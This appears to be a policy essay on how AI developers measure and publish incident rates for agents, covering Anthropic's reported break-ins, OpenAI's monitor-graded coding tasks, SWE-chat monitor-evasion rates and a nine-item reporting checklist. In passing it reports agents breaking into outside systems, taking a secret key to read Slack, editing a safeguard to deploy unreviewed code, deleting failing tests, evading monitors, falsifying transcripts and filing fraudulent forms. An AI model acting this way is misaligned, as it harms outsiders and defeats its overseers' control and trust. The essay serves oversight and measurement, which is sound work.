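| Transluce's own work | 0.0% of 3,671 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

Each behavior occurred in about 2 percent of SWE-chat sessions and about 1.1 percent of sessions in the two sources combined, although the post's opening summary gives the 2 percent figure for all 8,600 sessions. Neither figure would have been a good forecast for Transluce, where at most one session had severe monitor evasion. The rate in SWE-chat was at least 70 times as high, even though both sets consist of real coding sessions. The users, projects and models differed, and Zhang warns that even comparisons between models in the data are unreliable because each model worked on different tasks. Evidently, a rate measured in one deployment can fail to predict the rate in another, just as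 a test rate can.

OpenAI's best public figures for its internal coding agents come from a simulation of real employee tasks. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had the model complete the final turn of 54,218 past Codex tasks, and a monitor graded the severity of each result from 0 to 4. Level 3 means something a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. The monitor flagged 34 tasks at level 3 or above (0.063 percent, exact interval 0.043 to 0.088 percent). The older GPT-5.6 Sol had 73 flags on the same tasks.

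In one flagged case, an employee asked the model to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, the model edited a safeguard to deploy code from an unreviewed branch. Neither model had a case at level 4, which is for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan, but by the rule of three this rules out only rates above about 1 in 18,000. OpenAI cautions that the figures are more useful for judging risk inside the company than for measuring safety outside it, because the two settings differ.

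These rates are much higher than 1 in 47,002, but they don't show that agents are more dangerous in ordinary use than in hacking exercises, because they count different kinds of events. An agent that deletes a failing test deceives the person it works for, but within a project where it has permission to work, whereas a breach affects an outsider who gave no permission. Using a service's secret key without asking is closer to a breach, but the systems still belonged to the company running the agent. Adding such events to break-ins would produce a total that doesn't measure any particular kind of incident.

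The milder behaviors could still be useful as warning signs if they rose and fell with the rate of break-ins. To use them in a forecast, a developer would need to know how many severe cases of monitor evasion occur for each break-in, which would require observing some break-ins in deployment. Zhang's sample of 8,600 sessions is far too small for that. Even if someone searched every session and found no break-ins, that would rule out only rates above about 1 in 2,900. Ruling out July's rate would take about 141,000 sessions without a break-in.

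Developers already have that many sessions. OpenAI now monitors all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, so it could calculate a rate by dividing the number of break-ins that reviewers confirm by the number of sessions monitored. That rate would exclude any break-ins the monitor missed, but it would come from real customers' tasks, run with the actual harness and safeguards.

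## What should a published incident rate include?

If OpenAI publishes a rate like that, readers will need several other facts to interpret it. News coverage of Anthropic's September figures shows how such figures can be misread without them. Anthropic had already found all four incidents when it scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, but The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported that the scan had been required to find them. The headline also counted models that "reached the open internet", a much weaker criterion than breaking into a company's systems.

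Anthropic explained all of this in its introduction, but described three searches and two totals in a few sentences. A fixed list of fields would make the searches and totals harder to confuse.

### A reporting checklist

Anyone who publishes an incident rate, including a rate of zero, should give nine things:

1. Definition and severity threshold: what counts as an incident, and how serious it has to be. Without a stated threshold, a developer can lower its rate by ignoring milder cases.
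2. Unit: whether the numerator counts incidents, affected episodes or actions, and whether the denominator counts episodes, hours or transcripts. In July, counting affected episodes instead of incidents doubled the rate.
3. Counts: the number of incidents, affected episodes and independent clusters, such as separate exercises or evaluation partners. Readers need the clusters to judge how much independent evidence there is.
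4. Exposure: the number of episodes in which an incident was possible, for each model and environment. A developer then can't hide a high rate by adding harmless episodes, and readers can compare models on the same tasks.
5. Search: how it worked, which episodes it covered, and what share of planted incidents it found. A low count may otherwise just mean a poor search.
6. Interval: a 95% interval and the assumptions behind it, because the same three incidents support very different ranges under different assumptions.
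7. Dates: the period in which the episodes ran, and the date on which counting stopped. Recent incidents may not have turned up yet.
8. Revisions: every earlier figure, with the date of each change and the reason for it. Readers who saw an old figure can then find out what happened to it.
9. Limits: the models, tasks and deployments to which the rate does not apply. Otherwise people will apply it to ordinary use.

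*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses the OECD's definition of an incident, which is an event where the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a hazard. The July break-ins were incidents under this definition, while the malicious code that a maintainer refused in AISI's test was probably only a hazard.

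The visa applications are harder to classify. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) report in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that an Anthropic model submitted 19 in August and one in May. A State Department official said the department had processed none of them and its systems were never compromised. Stan quotes Anthropic as saying that the cases in its October report had "minimal real-world impact", but a White House task force called the use of government systems "fraudulent". A developer could avoid much of this argument by listing hazards and incidents separately.

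The unit is also easy to get wrong. Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026) stated that Anthropic had seen Claude submit forms improperly three times, and listed two evaluations and internal use. These seem to be settings rather than individual events, since the State Department alone received 20 applications.

Slashdot also quotes Anthropic's explanation that Claude completes each evaluation task "hundreds or thousands of times". If the July runs were clustered this way, the 141,006 episodes covered only about 700 different tasks at 200 runs each, or about 70 at 2,000 runs each. Three of those tasks produced incidents. The number of tasks would therefore be a better guide to the strength of the evidence than the number of episodes.

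### A model statement for July 2026

Anthropic could have summarized the July result like this:

> In July 2026, Anthropic searched 141,006 cybersecurity evaluation runs and found three incidents, which involved six runs. That is one incident per 47,002 runs searched. The 95% interval is 1 in 228,000 to 1 in 16,000, assuming the incidents were independent and the search missed none. Anthropic has not published how many runs had internet access or what share of incidents its search would find, so the rate per run with internet access could be much higher. The one-in-47,002 rate does not apply to ordinary customer use.

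The table gives the full statement, with the September revision beside it.

| Field | July 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Unauthorized access to a real organization's systems | Same |
| Incidents | 3 | 4 |
| Affected episodes | 6 | 7 |
| Clusters | 3 exercises, 1 evaluation partner | Still 1 evaluation partner |
| Episodes searched | 141,006 | 141,006 plus a missed set (size not published) |
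| Exposed episodes | Not published | Not published |
| Episodes by model and environment | Not published | Not published |
| Search method | Agentic search | Same, plus a scan of the missed set |
| Search sensitivity | Not published | Not published |
| Expected incidents in a repeat (95% interval) | 0.62 to 8.77 | 1.09 to 10.24 |
| Rate per episode searched (95% interval) | 1 in 228,000 to 1 in 16,000 | No rate possible without the size of the missed set |
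| Period covered | Not published (earliest incident: April 2026) | Not published (earliest incident: January 2026) |
| Data cut-off | 23 July 2026 at the latest, when testing stopped | Not published |
| Separate wider scan | None | About 481 million transcripts, no further incidents as severe |
| Does not apply to | Ordinary use, or models with safeguards on | Same |

One useful limit survives the missing fields. If only some of the episodes were exposed, or the search missed some incidents, the rate per exposed episode must be higher than the rate per episode searched. The July data therefore support a lower limit of 1 in 228,000 on the rate per exposed episode, whatever the missing numbers turn out to be. They don't support any useful upper limit. (The lower limit still assumes independent incidents. If the misunderstanding with Irregular counts as a single event, it falls to 1 in 1.9 million.)

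The September column has no rate, which is inconvenient for readers who want the latest figure. The July rate should stay visible, with a note that the search behind it was incomplete. The 481 million transcripts should have their own row because they belong to a different search of different material.

Anthropic promised in July to update its post if any details changed. The update note on that post, from 3 August, corrects the name of an OpenAI evaluation. Anthropic announced the fourth incident in a separate post, so a reader who finds only the July post could easily miss it.

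Changes in interpretation also belong in the revision history. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment. In September, it wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims" about what Claude believed, and identified two forms of misalignment, biased reasoning and recklessness. The September summary also mentions that Opus 4.7 deleted records, which the July post did not mention. These changes don't affect the number of incidents, but a reader might now take the incidents more seriously.

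### How the disclosures compare

The next table compares three disclosures with the checklist. The OpenAI column covers the Hugging Face attack and relies on the investigation by Wijk and colleagues.

| | Anthropic | AISI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Unauthorized access to real systems | Any unsanctioned action towards outsiders | Taking part in one attack |
| Counts | 4 incidents in 7 runs | 19 actions in 10 runs | 1 attack by about 700 agents |
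| Denominator | 141,006 runs plus a missed set | 122 runs | "Tens of thousands" of agents |
| Exposure | Not published | Every run, by design | About 1,200 agents used the message board |
| Models | Named, without run totals | Run totals for the main models | Main models identified |
| Search | Method outlined, a gap disclosed | Review of all runs | About 1,300 transcripts, gaps disclosed |
| Can readers calculate an interval? | Only per episode searched | Yes, by model | Only very roughly |
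| Dates | Period not published | Runs stopped on 28 July 2026 | 26 June to 13 July 2026 |
| Revisions | Separate post in September | Follow-up in October | More data after each of two reports |
| Stated conditions or limits | Safeguards off, ordinary use unlikely to be affected | Safeguards off, network open | Earlier and later incidents out of scope |
| Outside check | METR review under way | Anthropic analyzed its own model's runs | METR and Redwood Research |

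AISI's denominator is the clearest, partly because 122 runs are easy to review and describe. Its 8.2 percent rate still needs a date because, as Anthropic notes, open internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time but no longer is.

Anthropic searched far more episodes than the others and disclosed that its search had failed. OpenAI gave outsiders the most access, letting them read the agents' raw reasoning and inviting them back twice to clear up questions about the data and fill gaps. Wijk and colleagues were also open about the weaknesses of their evidence. Their datasets left out a small fraction of the activity, and agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the evaluated transcripts. The researchers had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

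OpenAI's denominator is the vaguest of the three. If "tens of thousands" means anything from 20,000 to 100,000, the share of agents that joined the attack was between 0.7 and 3.5 percent, before allowing for statistical uncertainty.

METR may eventually fill some of the gaps in Anthropic's column. Its agreement with Anthropic gives it access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement's initial term was eight weeks, with an option to extend, and would have ended on 4 November if it began on the day of Anthropic's announcement. On 5 December, METR's home page listed its OpenAI investigation and an assessment of how quickly AI research was accelerating at Anthropic, but no report on the four incidents.

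### What do existing rules and proposals require?

Ezell and colleagues recommend what incident reports should include, and what developers and deployers should retain and hand over on request, to help investigators explain an incident. They distinguish three kinds of cause: system factors such as training data, contextual factors such as malicious instructions on a webpage, and cognitive errors such as misunderstanding a request. An investigator needs activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools to work out which were involved.

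Those records would help explain the July break-ins, but a rate also depends on the episodes without incidents. Developers would need to keep at least a short record of each episode, including the model, the environment, the length of the run and whether the network was open.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the root causes of the most serious ones in depth, ideally through independent researchers. A systematic log would at least make the incident counts in published rates more comparable.

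On 9 October 2026, the leaders of the White House's Super Intelligence Force wrote that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and remedy any harm. Curi and colleagues published the full statement, in which the task force did not define an incident, set a severity threshold or request the number of episodes searched, which is the denominator of an incident rate. Curi and colleagues point out that the task force also didn't specify any penalties.

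The requirement may become more specific. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day window for deciding how the government should handle AI. The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers that will cover "model control and accountability". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) adds that Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary, will build a system for labs to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, but adding a field for the number of exposed episodes to a reporting form would cost the government little.

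US congressman Greg Casar came closer to asking for a denominator. In August, he asked Anthropic which period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, and whether the three incidents were the only ones. On 2 September, he complained that Anthropic had not fully answered. He also asked whether anyone had collected network logs, which could help show how many episodes were exposed. A week later, Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident.

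Disclosing incidents immediately can make a rate less reliable. Anthropic chose an agentic search partly because it was in a hurry to disclose the July incidents, and that hurry also limited its early analysis of what Claude believed. Developers could avoid this problem by publishing twice. They would first quickly tell the victims and the public what had happened and give a provisional count, then publish the full statement once they had audited the environments and tested their search.

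### Should anyone publish a single number?

People have to make decisions about agents whether or not anyone publishes a rate. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and argues that it should do the same for the most severe AI risks. Painter (2026), METR's president, made the broader point in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* that policymakers need reliable information about what AI systems have done. Withholding a rate also doesn't keep bad numbers out of circulation. If developers publish a count and a total but no rate, someone else will calculate one, as Live in the Future did when it turned July's count into 777 escapes a year.

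btw.media made the opposing argument, that a number looks more certain than it is. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) raises the more basic concern that companies don't make standardized claims about risk that others can check, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might undermine human control. She is writing about loss of control in general, where methods are less developed than they are for counting break-ins. But her conclusion that companies should publish the evidence applies here too, because a rate alone doesn't show how weak the search or the denominator may be.

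A possible compromise is to publish a range for each of several scenarios. For July, it might look like this:

| Scenario | Incidents per exposed episode | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All episodes exposed, search found everything | 1 in 47,002 | 1 in 228,000 to 1 in 16,000 |
| 10% exposed, search found half | 1 in 2,350 | 1 in 11,400 to 1 in 800 |
| 1% exposed, search found half | 1 in 235 | 1 in 1,140 to 1 in 80 |

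This deals with false precision fairly well. Readers are unlikely to mistake 1 in 47,002 for a precise estimate when the rate in the next row is 20 times as high.

The ranges are more useful for some decisions than for others. Suppose a developer plans another 100,000 runs and is deciding whether to check every network connection first. If all the connections were open, we would expect about 2 break-ins in the first scenario, 43 in the second and 426 in the third. The check is worth making in all three. The ranges are less useful to an insurer setting a premium, because the expected losses differ by a factor of 200. But exposure accounts for a factor of 100 and the search for only a factor of 2, so the insurer should ask for an audit of the environments before quoting a price.

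Even if developers describe their scenarios, they can report a lower incident rate by searching less thoroughly. For example, two developers might each have ten incidents in 100,000 exposed episodes. If one finds nine of them and the other finds two, they will report rates of 1 in 11,111 and 1 in 50,000, and the second will look more than four times as safe because its search was worse.

Quoting an upper limit that accounts for the search's sensitivity reverses this. Suppose each developer plants 60 test incidents, and the better search finds 54 while the worse one finds 12. Dividing the upper limit for each count by the lower limit for that search's sensitivity gives an upper limit of about 1 in 4,700 for the better search and 1 in 1,500 for the worse one. A developer that never tested its search would have no upper limit to quote, which gives it a reason to run the test.

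Developers could still game the scenarios, for example by leaving out the row with 1 percent exposure, which would make the risk look smaller, much as padding the denominator does. Someone other than the developer should choose the scenarios, preferably before the search begins. This could happen if the government ran the exercise Carpenter proposes. Counting the exposed episodes would be better still, because it would replace guesses about exposure with a measurement.

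With those conditions, reporting a range for each scenario meets most of the objections on both sides. The developer should make the upper limit the easiest figure to quote, since journalists and officials will usually repeat only one number. If it can't calculate an upper limit, it should say so in its summary before giving any rate.

A demanding standard could also deter developers from publishing anything. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that their investigation might discourage companies from inviting outside researchers after future incidents. A statement with several fields marked "not published" could have a similar effect, because it makes a company that disclosed something look worse than one that disclosed nothing. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring the same statement from every developer that runs large agent evaluations, including those that found no incidents.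 In August, METR promised a more detailed update on the scan of its own evaluations. That update would be a good place to publish the number of runs.
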